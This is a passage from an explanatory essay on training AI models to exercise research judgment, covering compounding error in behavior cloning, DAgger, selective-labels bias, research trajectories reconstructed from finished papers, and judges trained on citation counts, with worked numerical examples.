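Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why a clone that rarely errs can still do badly. Suppose it departs from the expert's choice on 2% of decisions. Over a project of 50 decisions, the probability that it never departs is

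$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A single mistake may do little harm, but it makes another more likely. The training data contain only situations that the expert's own choices led to, so a mistake puts the clone in an unfamiliar situation. If a clone of the linked-router researchers forgot to tune the old router in week 6, it would carry on with a 2% lead that existed mostly because the old router was untuned. Its training data would not show what to do in week 9 of such a project.

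This is compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case as a bound on the total cost $C$, where each of $T$ decisions costs between 0 and 1 and the clone's error rate in the expert's situations is $\epsilon$:

$$C(\text{clone}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

For 50 decisions and a 2% error rate, $T^2\epsilon$ is 50, which is the largest total loss possible over 50 decisions. The bound would therefore hold even for a model that chose at random.

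A simpler calculation shows the danger better. On average, the clone loses about 19 of its 50 decisions if its first mistake ruins every decision from then on, but only one if it recovers from each mistake at once. Research has both kinds of mistake. A bad learning rate may waste a day, while an unfair comparison can waste the months of work that follow it.

### Correcting the clone as it works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The clone first learns from the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert records what they would have done in each situation the clone reached. The clone trains on the old and new examples together, tries again, and the cycle repeats.

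The extra loss then grows with $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong choice can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake spoils at most three decisions, a 2% error rate over 50 decisions spoils about three in total. If nobody can undo a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

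DAgger works for coding agents when a stronger model serves as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix real software bugs. A model with four billion parameters solved 22.9% of the test problems after ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger model's successful runs, and 27.3% after DAgger. A model with eight billion parameters solved 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

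They also measured how far the smaller model's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the smaller model had reached by itself. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the gap shrank at first and then grew as training went on, while under DAgger it stayed small. This is fairly direct evidence that drift was part of the problem.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had a weaker model start each task and a stronger one take over at a random point. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the stronger one then found and fixed. Training on the stronger model's part of these runs raised the success rate by 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one, relative to ordinary imitation. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the software's tests, but training on runs with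 long stretches of rereading the same files still made the model worse.

In both studies, the teacher could easily answer any number of questions. A lab that wants its best model to learn research judgment has no stronger model to ask, so human researchers would have to study thousands of half-broken projects and write down what they would do next. Old logs don't contain these answers. The closest substitute is an agent session in which a researcher interrupts to correct the agent, though researchers correct only the mistakes they notice.

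### When the length of a project matters less

Foster and colleagues found that long tasks are not always as hard to imitate as the older bound suggests. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, $R$ the largest possible total, $n$ the number of recorded projects and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

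$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of decisions in a project. With a million possible policies, 599 recorded projects (the size of ResearchTrails) and a reward of 1 for a successful project, the clone's success rate would be within 23 percentage points of the expert's, with 95% confidence, whether each project had 22 decisions or 50. A language model can represent far more than a million policies, so the 23-point figure is only an illustration.

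This is consistent with the 36% figure, because a clone that errs on 2% of decisions will still depart from the expert's decisions at some point in most long projects. Foster and colleagues argue that the clone's chance of departing anywhere in a project shrinks as it is trained on more projects, so its error rate per decision can be lower when projects are longer.

| Condition | Does research meet it? |
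|---|---|
| Training maximizes the log-probability of the expert's choices | Yes, because ordinary fine-tuning does this |
| The model uses the same parameters at every step | Yes, for language models |
| The total reward has a fixed limit, however long the project | Yes, if each project counts as one success or failure |
| The expert always makes the same choice in the same situation | No, because researchers differ |
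| The model can represent the expert's way of choosing | Doubtful, if the record omits things the expert knew |

Learning is slower when the fourth condition doesn't hold. Halving the gap can then take four times as many projects instead of twice as many. If every decision earns its own reward, the number of projects needed can again grow with the square of project length.

Foster and colleagues' experiments also suggest caution. Task length made little difference when they cloned an expert at a walking simulation or an Atari game. It did matter when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated rule. Research is probably more like the bracket task, since a good choice in week 10 depends on what happened in weeks 1 to 9.

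The last condition is the most worrying for anyone training on incomplete records. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study models that cannot represent the expert, which can happen when the expert has information the model lacks. The error can then grow in proportion to the length of the task, even when a much better model was available to the learner. They prove that no change to the step-by-step loss fully removes this effect. They found another method that does, but it is too hard to compute in practice. Records that leave out the expert's results and reasons can therefore bring back compounding error.

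### A lab with two kinds of idea

Even a perfect copy of researchers' decisions is only as good as those decisions. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 ideas over several years. 900 of them adjust an existing method, and 10% of these succeed. The other 100 replace the method, and 20% succeed. The lab would do better if it tried more replacements, but nobody there has counted how often each kind of idea succeeds.

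Suppose a field publishes 90 papers on approach A and 20 on approach B. To someone who reads only the papers, A looks more than four times as promising. But the papers leave out failed attempts, so the reader can't work out how often either approach succeeds. The 20 successes for B could have come from 50 attempts, a success rate of 40%, or from 400, a rate of 5%.

With the full log, there are three obvious ways to train a model.

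| Training method | How often the model picks B | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clone every choice | 10% | 11% |
| Clone only the choices that succeeded | 18% | 11.8% |
| Estimate each type's success rate and pick the higher | 100% | 20% |

A model that copies every logged choice would match the lab's success rate, $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 11\%$. A model rewarded for matching recorded decisions, as in the ResearchTrails experiment, would learn the same thing. Training only on the successes barely helps, because A is so common that it still makes up 82% of them.

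Repeating the process would help more. In each new round, the model would propose ideas, and the lab would test them and retrain the model on the successes. The ratio of B to A would double each time, so after four rounds the model would choose B 64% of the time and succeed 16.4% of the time. But every round after the first requires running new experiments and judging each result, which makes this a slow form of reinforcement learning.

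Estimating success rates gets to the right answer immediately, and it depends on the failures. The estimate for B is 20 successes out of 100, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. For A it is 1 point. The gap between them is about 2.4 times its own standard error, which is good evidence for B, though not conclusive.

### Results only for the options someone tried

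Now suppose the lab had a reason for choosing B so rarely. At each of 1,000 decision points it could pursue an A idea or a B idea, and it chose B only at the 100 points where B looked unusually promising. An A idea would have had a 10% chance of success at any of the 1,000 points, but the 900 B ideas the lab passed over would have succeeded only 5% of the time.

The log looks exactly the same as before, but a model that always chose B would now succeed at a rate of

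$$\frac{100 \times 0.20 + 900 \times 0.05}{1000} = 6.5\%$$

That is about a third of the estimate from the log and well below the lab's own 11%. The standard error of 4 points does not include this bias, because it covers only chance variation among the 100 ideas the lab ran. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points, but the estimate would still be 13.5 points too high.

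This is the selective labels problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to recommend refusing a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records when it recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused.

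D'Amour explains that such data can still put bounds on a policy's success rate. The lower bound comes from assuming that every untried case would have failed, and the upper bound from assuming that every one would have succeeded. For a policy of always choosing B, these are 20 and 920 successes in 1,000, so the log alone shows only that the success rate is between 2% and 92%.

### The same log with different reasons

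Suppose instead that the lab chose A 900 times because B ideas needed a large computing cluster, which was available one week in ten. The cluster's availability had nothing to do with how good each B idea was, so the 100 the lab tried were a fair sample and the 20% estimate is sound.

| Why the lab rarely chose B | Always choosing B | Cloning every choice without the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster was usually busy | 20% | 11% |
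| Most B ideas looked unpromising | 6.5% | 9.7% |

The right lesson is to choose B much more often in the first case and to keep the lab's policy in the second, but the choices and results don't show which case applies.

A clone in the first case learns a local constraint as a general lesson, so it would still choose A nine times in ten at a company with plenty of computers. Air Street Press gives an example from biology, in which a model trained on decisions from a lab without a cryo-electron microscope learns that cryo-electron microscopy is rarely worth using.

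In the second case, the clone does worse than the people it copied. It has learned to choose B 10% of the time but not when to choose it, so it picks B ideas at random and succeeds 9.7% of the time, while the lab succeeds 11% of the time. If the record included whatever made some B ideas look promising, a clone could match the lab.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that popular imitation methods assume the learner can see everything the expert used. They give a test for when imitation is possible even if some of that information is hidden, but the test requires knowing how the hidden factors affect choices and outcomes. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that recorded demonstrations are often useless for imitation if the hidden factors are distributed differently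 where the model will work. Moving from a lab with a busy cluster to one with a free cluster is such a change.

Interaction can also help when the expert knows more than the learner. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), learners that acted for themselves and received the expert's corrections could eventually match such an expert, as long as early mistakes were recoverable. Methods that used only recorded demonstrations struggled.

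Recording every reason would still not supply the missing results. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that standard statistical corrections often fail too, even when the data contain everything the experts saw. The paper suggests using cases where experts consistently agree. That is reasonable when the experts have learned from past failures, but consistency alone doesn't show that they have, since the chemistry students who ran nearly everything at pH 8 were also consistent.

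### Whether a clone can beat the people it copies

A model trained to copy people's decisions can outperform them if it combines the decisions of many people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on online chess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

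The improvement appeared only when the models nearly always played the move they considered most probable. This works like a vote. If many weak players each blunder in their own way, the most common move is often a good one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model which instead samples moves in proportion to their probabilities can't beat the best player it learned from, because its results are an average of everyone's. (The proof assumes that every player contributes equally to every position.)

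Voting fails when people make the same mistake. In the original version of the invented lab, a model that made the most common choice would always pick A and succeed 10% of the time, slightly less than the lab. Machine learning researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so many of their errors probably don't cancel out.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested voting with simulated experts and invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on all of them got more than 80% right. They also describe two other ways a model can gain from a group. It can follow different people on different subjects, which works if people mostly write about what they know. It can also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer alone.

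A model could plausibly gain in these ways from researchers who specialize in optimizers, data or hardware. This doesn't require outcome labels during training, but when these specialists disagree about what to try next, the model needs results to learn whom to follow. In chess, the experimenters could also easily check that pooling had worked by playing games against a standard program.

Clones also have the advantage of speed and numbers. Ten independent attempts by a clone with an 11% success rate have a 69% chance of at least one success, but somebody has to recognize it. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 80% of successes and wrongly accepts 20% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about 9 successes and 18 failures, so two-thirds of what it accepts will be wrong. Clones also share the original's habits, and their experiments take as much computing time as a human's would.

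Offline reinforcement learning is the most direct way to do better than the people whose decisions were logged. It learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and their rewards, without running new experiments. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that it can learn good policies from poor demonstrations. With sufficiently varied data, it can outperform a policy trained to copy an expert, especially on long tasks. The tests used robot simulations, mazes and Atari games, all of which supply a reward automatically.

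In the invented lab, estimating the two success rates and picking the higher is the simplest form of offline reinforcement learning, and it has the same weakness. Many of these methods are deliberately pessimistic about actions with little data. A cautious learner might subtract two standard errors from each estimate, which gives 8% for A and 12% for B, so it would still choose B. If the lab had tried only promising B ideas, that choice would still be wrong, because subtracting standard errors guards against small samples but doesn't correct for the 100 B ideas being unrepresentative.

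Somebody also has to decide which of the 1,000 ideas succeeded. Suppose 15% of failed A ideas look like successes because the lab compares them with weak baselines, while only 2% of failed B ideas do. The measured success rates are then

$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 23.5\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.02 = 21.6\%$$

and the learner prefers A. The weak reward that made imitation attractive in the first place has returned. A log of past decisions lets a model reuse verdicts that people have already reached, but it can't make those verdicts more accurate.

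### Paying to run the second choice

Air Street Press suggests that funders reserve a small part of a grant for second-choice experiments, on condition that the lab deposits both the record of the decision and the result.

Suppose the lab that tried only promising B ideas picks 60 of the 900 it passed over at random, and runs them too. About 3 will succeed. Each of the 60 represents 15 of the ideas it passed over, so the estimate for always choosing B becomes

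$$\frac{20 + 15 \times 3}{1000} = 6.5\%$$

with a standard error of about 2.5 points. For 6% more experiments, the lab has learned that the 20% figure was badly wrong. It hasn't learned for certain that the neglected B ideas were worse than A. Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one with the reliability that researchers usually aim for would take about 240 runs, nearly a quarter of everything the lab had done.

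Choosing which rejected ideas to test at random matters because testing only the close calls would bias the sample. Air Street Press would run the second choice where both options are plausible and the stakes justify the cost. That is a sensible way to spend a grant, but the ideas that nearly won are the best of those the lab rejected. If 15% of them succeeded, a model trained on those results might learn to favor rejected ideas far more often than the lab did, even though most were much weaker than the ones tested. A lab could address this by drawing lots to decide which rejected ideas to test and recording the odds it gave each one. Close calls could get better odds, as long as ideas dismissed in a sentence have some chance.

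Effort is harder to control. The analysis that D'Amour describes assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on how someone reached it. The linked-router team spent three weeks rescuing its diverged runs, but researchers who wanted to pursue A may not do the same for a B experiment that fails at first. A halfhearted trial would make B look worse than it was and seem to confirm the lab's taste.

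The proposal is most practical where experiments are cheap and their results are easy to compare. Air Street Press cites a robotic chemist at Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, used each result to choose the next ones, and found mixtures six times more active than those it started with. People had chosen the goal and the range of ingredients beforehand. Small training runs also meet these conditions, but testing the second choice for a large run could cost as much as testing the first, so the record of the most expensive decisions in machine learning will usually have a single outcome.

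## Research steps reconstructed from finished papers

Nearly all successful research projects produce a paper, but few projects keep a usable record of the decisions made along the way. Several groups have therefore had a language model start from a finished paper and write out research steps that could have led to it, then trained another model on those steps.

Reconstructing research steps from a finished paper is difficult because the writer already knows the results. This can cause hindsight leakage, in which later knowledge enters a record that should contain only what people knew at the time. For example, a model that had read the linked-router paper might have its imaginary researchers wonder in the first hour whether routers behave differently on code, though the two researchers in the invented project noticed this only in week 6.

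### How IdeaTrail hides the ending

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) reconstructs the steps leading to a research proposal, which is derived from a paper that people selected for its quality. A Generator writes the visible steps. It is given a broad research question, the steps so far, its own notes, and tools for searching and reading, but not the proposal. An Advisor, which is given the proposal, checks that each step is grounded in sources the Generator has found, comes in a sensible causal order, reads naturally, and doesn't give away the proposal too early.

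To prevent leaks, the pipeline splits the proposal into parts, such as the thesis, the method and the evaluation. "Leakage locks" then keep certain parts out of the text until a given stage. For the linked-router paper, one lock might hold back the idea of linking layers until the Generator has compared several papers on routing. The search tools also have a cutoff date, so they shouldn't return later work. A trajectory fails if the Generator searches for a paper's full title before any search has returned it, because the Generator must have already known the paper.

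The Generator writes up to four files in order: a list of checked claims, a synthesis of the tensions between papers, a list of candidate ideas with the reasons for choosing among them, and a full proposal. After the third file, a judge compares the chosen idea with the target. Of the 1,170 trajectories, 688 continued to a proposal. Guo kept the other 482 as idea-only examples, since an idea that has drifted from the target may still be useful.

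The median trajectory has 134 messages and about 111,000 tokens. Almost 88% of the tool calls search for material or read it.

Hiding the target from the Generator prevents the crudest leaks, but the Advisor's rejections still carry information about the target. Suppose the Generator proposes a search that leads towards the target 20% of the time, and the Advisor accepts 90% of those searches and 30% of the others. The share of accepted searches that lead towards the target is then

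$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

These figures are invented, but any filter that discourages drift will have some effect of this kind. A model trained on the accepted steps learns from examples in which researchers are luckier than real ones. Guo acknowledges that the trajectories may be "more coherent and convergent than research in the wild".

Little evidence is available yet about the quality of IdeaTrail's data. In the release, 754 trajectories are graded A, 44 B and 31 C, and 341 have no grade, but Guo warns that the grades aren't a general scale of quality. Of the individual turns, 34% are labeled high value, 46% normal and 16% low. Guo reports no large human evaluation and no experiment showing that training on IdeaTrail improves a research agent.

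### A search with a rejected draft

*Agentic-Ideation* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) did train an agent, using a cruder way to hide the target. The model that chooses each step can see the published idea. At every step it writes a private thought, which compares the current state with the target and picks the next action, and a public thought, which justifies that action as if the target didn't exist. Only the public thought goes into the training data. The method produced a usable trajectory on the first attempt, while an unguided model needed 12 attempts on average to arrive at the paper's idea.

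Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,646 trajectories by behavior cloning. They left the search results out of the loss so that the model learned only to choose actions and write thoughts. They print a shortened trajectory that the trained agent produced without seeing a target. The trajectory is about diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps.

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
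|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for a weakness shared by the papers it had found | Small errors grow as the model removes noise, and nothing corrects them along the way. |
| 2 | Listed papers that cite work on guiding a model with a worse version of itself | Newer work on self-guidance |
| 3 | Listed papers that cite a method for erasing and redoing parts of a text | A paper on correcting errors in text models |
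| 4 | Looked up that paper's abstract | A way to train a model to correct errors |
| 5 | Drafted an idea: redo the regions of an image where the model has low confidence | First draft |
| 6 | Checked the draft for novelty | Rejected as too close to RePaint, an existing method |
| 7 | Revised the idea: learn from the model's own error signals which regions to redo | Final idea |

Papers leave out steps like Step 6, and checking an idea for novelty is a good habit to teach. But the agent rejected the draft because it resembled earlier work. Nobody ran an experiment on either version, so the trajectory contains no evidence that the second is better.

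Four language models scored the trained agent's ideas 6.67 out of 10 on average, against 5.90 for the same model before training and 5.96 for the best of four existing systems. Human experts also rated the trained agent higher, at 6.45 against 5.55 for the untrained model. Some of this gain probably comes from access to the literature, since the untrained model had no search tools. The trained agent scored 5.99 without its main search tool, but an agent that has learned to rely on search may do unusually badly without it.

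The private thought also creates a problem that the scores can't reveal. Let $g$ be the hidden target, $h$ the visible history and $q(a \mid h, g)$ the probability that the guided writer chooses action $a$. The trained agent never sees $g$, so the best it can learn is an average over the targets that could follow the same history:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\, q(a \mid h, g)$$

Suppose ten search directions look equally promising and only one leads to the target. A writer guided by the finished paper can take the right one immediately. An agent trained on the writer's trajectories has a 10% chance of picking it first, and would need 5.5 attempts on average if it tried the directions in random order. The agent will therefore reach many dead ends, but those trajectories contain few examples of recognizing one and turning back.

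### Whether the reconstructed reasoning helps

A better test of reconstructed reasoning is to train on the same papers with and without it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, did this with 2,823 papers from 2024. From each paper they extracted a research question, up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and a proposal that its authors might have written beforehand. A language model then wrote reasoning that connected the earlier papers to the proposal by identifying gaps in them and borrowing ideas to fill those gaps.

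They tested the trained models on questions from 819 papers published in 2025. For each generated proposal $\hat P$, a search retrieved the ten most similar 2025 papers, $\mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat P)$, and a language model scored how closely the proposal matched each one. The proposal's score was the best match:

$$\text{FAS}(\hat P) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat P)} s(\hat P, p)$$

FAS stands for Future Alignment Score. The judge scored from 1 to 10, and the reported averages appear to have been multiplied by 10.

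| Model | No training | Trained on proposals only | Reasoning in one block before the proposal | Reasoning before each part of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.0 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Reasoning helped the two smaller models by 1.2 points and the largest by 4.6. This is the best evidence that invented reasoning can be useful training data. But a model may do better simply by writing some analysis before answering, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning has to resemble what researchers thought. A comparison with reasoning written for a different paper would have helped separate the two explanations.

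The score is also a poor measure of the ability to choose a question. Without training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 with only the research question, 51.3 with only the earlier papers, and 63.0 with both. Most of the useful information was therefore in the question, which came from the finished paper and isn't available to a researcher who is still deciding what to work on.

Human experts made 60 comparisons between the model's proposals and proposals derived from published papers. They preferred each kind 25 times and judged 10 pairs as ties. The three judges of each pair seldom all agreed, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the model's proposals. One, a method for trying several styles of reasoning on each problem, raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17%. But it used about 14 model calls per problem,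 while the methods it beat used at most five, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the value of knowing how the research turned out. Qwen3-8B was given a set of earlier papers, along with notes, mined from the finished paper, on how its authors had combined them. The model wrote research ideas with the notes in view, then trained to produce the same ideas without them. On 924 ICLR 2026 papers, its ideas met 16.3% of the criteria drawn from the real paper, up from 10.9% before training. No stronger model was involved, so the improvement must have come from the notes or from practice with the format. When a stronger model wrote the training examples, the figure rose to 21.7%. Training on natural-science papers alone also improved the machine learning ideas, which suggests that the model learned something more general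 than which topics are popular.

### The story behind an innovation

Other projects reconstruct an explanation instead of a full search. *Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) used GPT-5 to read 3,819 papers that the three largest machine learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights. For each paper, GPT-5 named the main predecessors and wrote a few hundred words on how the paper built on them. *Sci-Reasoning* sorts these accounts into 15 patterns. The most common were diagnosing a specific limitation and reframing the problem around it (24%) and importing an idea from another field (18%). *CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) contains 1,389 similar chains from earlier knowledge to a new contribution, 605 of them in AI and machine learning.

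One of Sci-Reasoning's examples is Andes, a system that delivers a chatbot's text to users at a comfortable pace. In the reconstructed story, existing systems maximize tokens produced per second, which isn't what a reader notices. Video streaming services had already solved a similar problem by measuring startup delay and smoothness. The researchers applied those measures to text and designed a scheduler around them.

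The story is clear and could well be true. Jiachen Liu is the first author of both Andes and Sci-Reasoning, so the team was unusually well placed to check it, but the published example doesn't compare it with what Liu remembers.

Liu and colleagues tested existing models instead of training one on the accounts. They gave the models the predecessors of 77 papers and asked for ten ideas each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced an idea that matched the real paper 49% of the time. This is impressive, but the predecessors are a strong hint. For example, the predecessors of Andes include papers on chatbot servers and papers on video streaming, and seeing them together reveals most of the idea behind it.

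To check their reconstructions, Chen and colleagues sent authors a list of the works that had supposedly shaped their paper, with an account of how the idea had formed. They received replies about 20 papers, and for 16 of these the authors were satisfied. Respondents named nine missing works in all and called only 3 of the 134 listed works unimportant. A language model can evidently work out which papers influenced a project. The survey is less informative about how the research proceeded, since authors may remember their projects much as they wrote them up, and a list of influences leaves out the dead ends.

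### Invented failures

The main objection to all this work is that it produces a plausible path to a known success, with made-up failures, rather than the path the researchers took. Guo replies that the stages in IdeaTrail are a design convention that gives research agents a stable target, and aren't meant to describe how every scientist works. Liu and colleagues concede that their accounts capture how researchers justify a contribution, which may differ from how they discovered it. Medawar complained about this difference in scientific papers in 1964, and reconstructions that start from papers have the same problem.

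For some skills, reconstructed steps are good enough. Students learn from textbook proofs that nobody discovered in that form, and an agent can learn to trace a claim to its source from an invented search. An invented reason can also be better than the real one. The linked-router researchers dropped hashing because a colleague once had trouble with it, but a language model would probably give a technical argument for the same decision.

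The reply is much weaker for skills that depend on how often things fail, such as deciding when to quit or how far to trust an early result. In the lab that tried 1,000 ideas, a learner would have to count real failures to discover that the neglected kind of idea did better. If a language model makes up the failures, the count reflects what the model learned in training. Some of the ideas that IdeaTrail's Generator rejects might have worked, but nobody has tried them.

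These datasets also end before the first experiment. A reconstruction of the linked-router project in IdeaTrail's format would cover roughly week 1 and end with a proposal. It would leave out the nine diverged runs and the argument about quitting. Because the targets are successful papers or proposals, the data also have few, if any, cases where the right decision was to abandon the whole project.

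### Comparing reconstructions with real histories

One way to settle the question would be to reconstruct projects whose real histories survive. Marin's failed cooldown would be a good test case because its record shows three failed fixes before z-loss worked. A model could receive only the final recipe and write the search that led to it. If it described four failed attempts and only one matched the record, it would have missed two of the three real failures and made up three that never happened. The project would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might remember the real history.

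An inaccurate reconstruction could still be useful for training. To test this, researchers could train one model on the real histories of a set of projects, a second on reconstructions of the same projects and a third on the papers alone. Each model would then choose experiments for new projects, and the researchers would run those experiments. Gong and colleagues' comparison of code histories with papers includes two of the three conditions, but not the experiments.

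Their histories would also be a poor match for IdeaTrail, since a code history begins roughly where a proposal ends. A fair comparison needs dated notes, searches and discarded ideas from before anyone wrote code. Records of failed attempts are hard to find even for later stages. Magas observes that public datasets of experimental attempts taken from lab notebooks remain scarce, although more scientists now keep their notebooks electronically. If the model trained on reconstructions did as well as the one trained on real histories, there would be much less reason to record researchers at work, because the papers needed for more reconstructions are already public.

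## Research judgment trained on citations, rubrics and leaderboards

Papers are public, and so are many verdicts on them, such as citation counts, journal acceptances and benchmark scores. If a model could learn research judgment from these verdicts, nobody would need to record how researchers work.

Research judgment includes at least three skills, and the two researchers on the linked-router project needed all of them. In week 1, they had to rank three ideas. They then had to plan how to test the one they chose. In week 6, when the router's lead shrank from 2% to 0.3%, they had to decide how to respond to this unexpected result. Four studies have trained models on public signals that might teach some of these skills.

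| Signal | Training data | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 720,341 pairs of papers | Pick the paper with more citations |
| Journal tiers | 2,094 to 5,593 short research pitches in each of eight social sciences | Predict how prestigious a journal published the study |
| Leaderboards | 10,619 pairs of methods | Predict which method scored higher on a benchmark |
| Rubrics | 6,872 research goals, each with a marking scheme taken from a paper | Write a plan that meets the marking scheme |

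### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as a measure of the research community's judgment. They started with 2.1 million preprints and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least eight and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count. Physics made up 83% of the pairs and computer science about 10%.

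The judge, a language model, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for picking the paper with more citations. The main test used 1,000 new pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the more-cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

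To check whether the judge had simply learned to recognize famous laboratories and fashionable topics, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, subfield and three-month period, and 245 pairs with similar topics. Training improved two Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, compared with 13 and 19 points on the main test. The larger judge also scored 81.4% on papers published after the release of the model it was built on, so it can't have been relying on memory.

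These controls are good, but they can't remove the effect of popularity, because the judge learned to predict it. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected total citations. In one of their examples, the judge ranks a paper on an optimization method above one on synthetic training data, partly because methods for generating data become outdated quickly. That is a sensible basis for forecasting citations, but it is little evidence of whether either idea is good.

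### A harder test of the same judge

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this judge on summaries that give a paper's question, motivation, method and planned experiments but not its results. Each pair of papers covered very similar topics and came from the same three months, and again one had at least twice the citation rate of the other. The judge was right 60.6% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. This was still the best result among the 23 existing systems tested.

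The judge scored only 51.6% on pairs of accepted and rejected conference submissions. Tong and colleagues reported 88.5% on a test that also used conference reviews, but they kept only papers from the top and bottom tenth of review scores. The median score gap in their test was about 6 points on a 10-point scale, while Xin and colleagues accepted gaps of half a point. Researchers rarely choose between an excellent idea and a terrible one, so the harder test is closer to their actual work.

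The judge had trained on abstracts, so the unfamiliar format may also have hurt its performance. But abstracts usually report results. The abstract of the linked-router paper would mention a 2% gain on code, which nobody knew about in week 1. A judge that needs such results is of limited use to someone who hasn't run the experiment yet.

Combining signals works better. Xin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 19,670 pairs drawn from reviews, citations and artificial comparisons. It scored 67.8% on the review pairs and 72.4% on the citation pairs. They then had it choose the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics. In 63.3% of the comparisons that were not ties, experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

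### Rewarding ideas that the judge likes

Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of their judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a well-cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and the reward for idea $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas and $w_i$ is the number of wins for idea $i$. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven scores about 0.71.

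After training on 4,000 papers, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator using the same judge model without its citation training, the generator's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences the judge model already had. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 when the generator worked from newer papers.

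The winners are also in doubt, because three other language models chose them by majority vote. Tong and colleagues found that this vote picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but that accuracy may not carry over to ideas written by a model. When Xin and colleagues had experts compare 50 human ideas with 50 written by language models, the citation-trained judge agreed with the experts on only 20% of the pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. The judge must have consistently favored something the experts didn't, most likely the style of machine-written text.

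A generator trained by such a judge could learn to write more in that style, and a jury of other models might not penalize it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found signs that models share some preferences that differ from human authors' preferences. Running the experiments that the trained generator proposed would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

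### Journal tiers and the experts' vote

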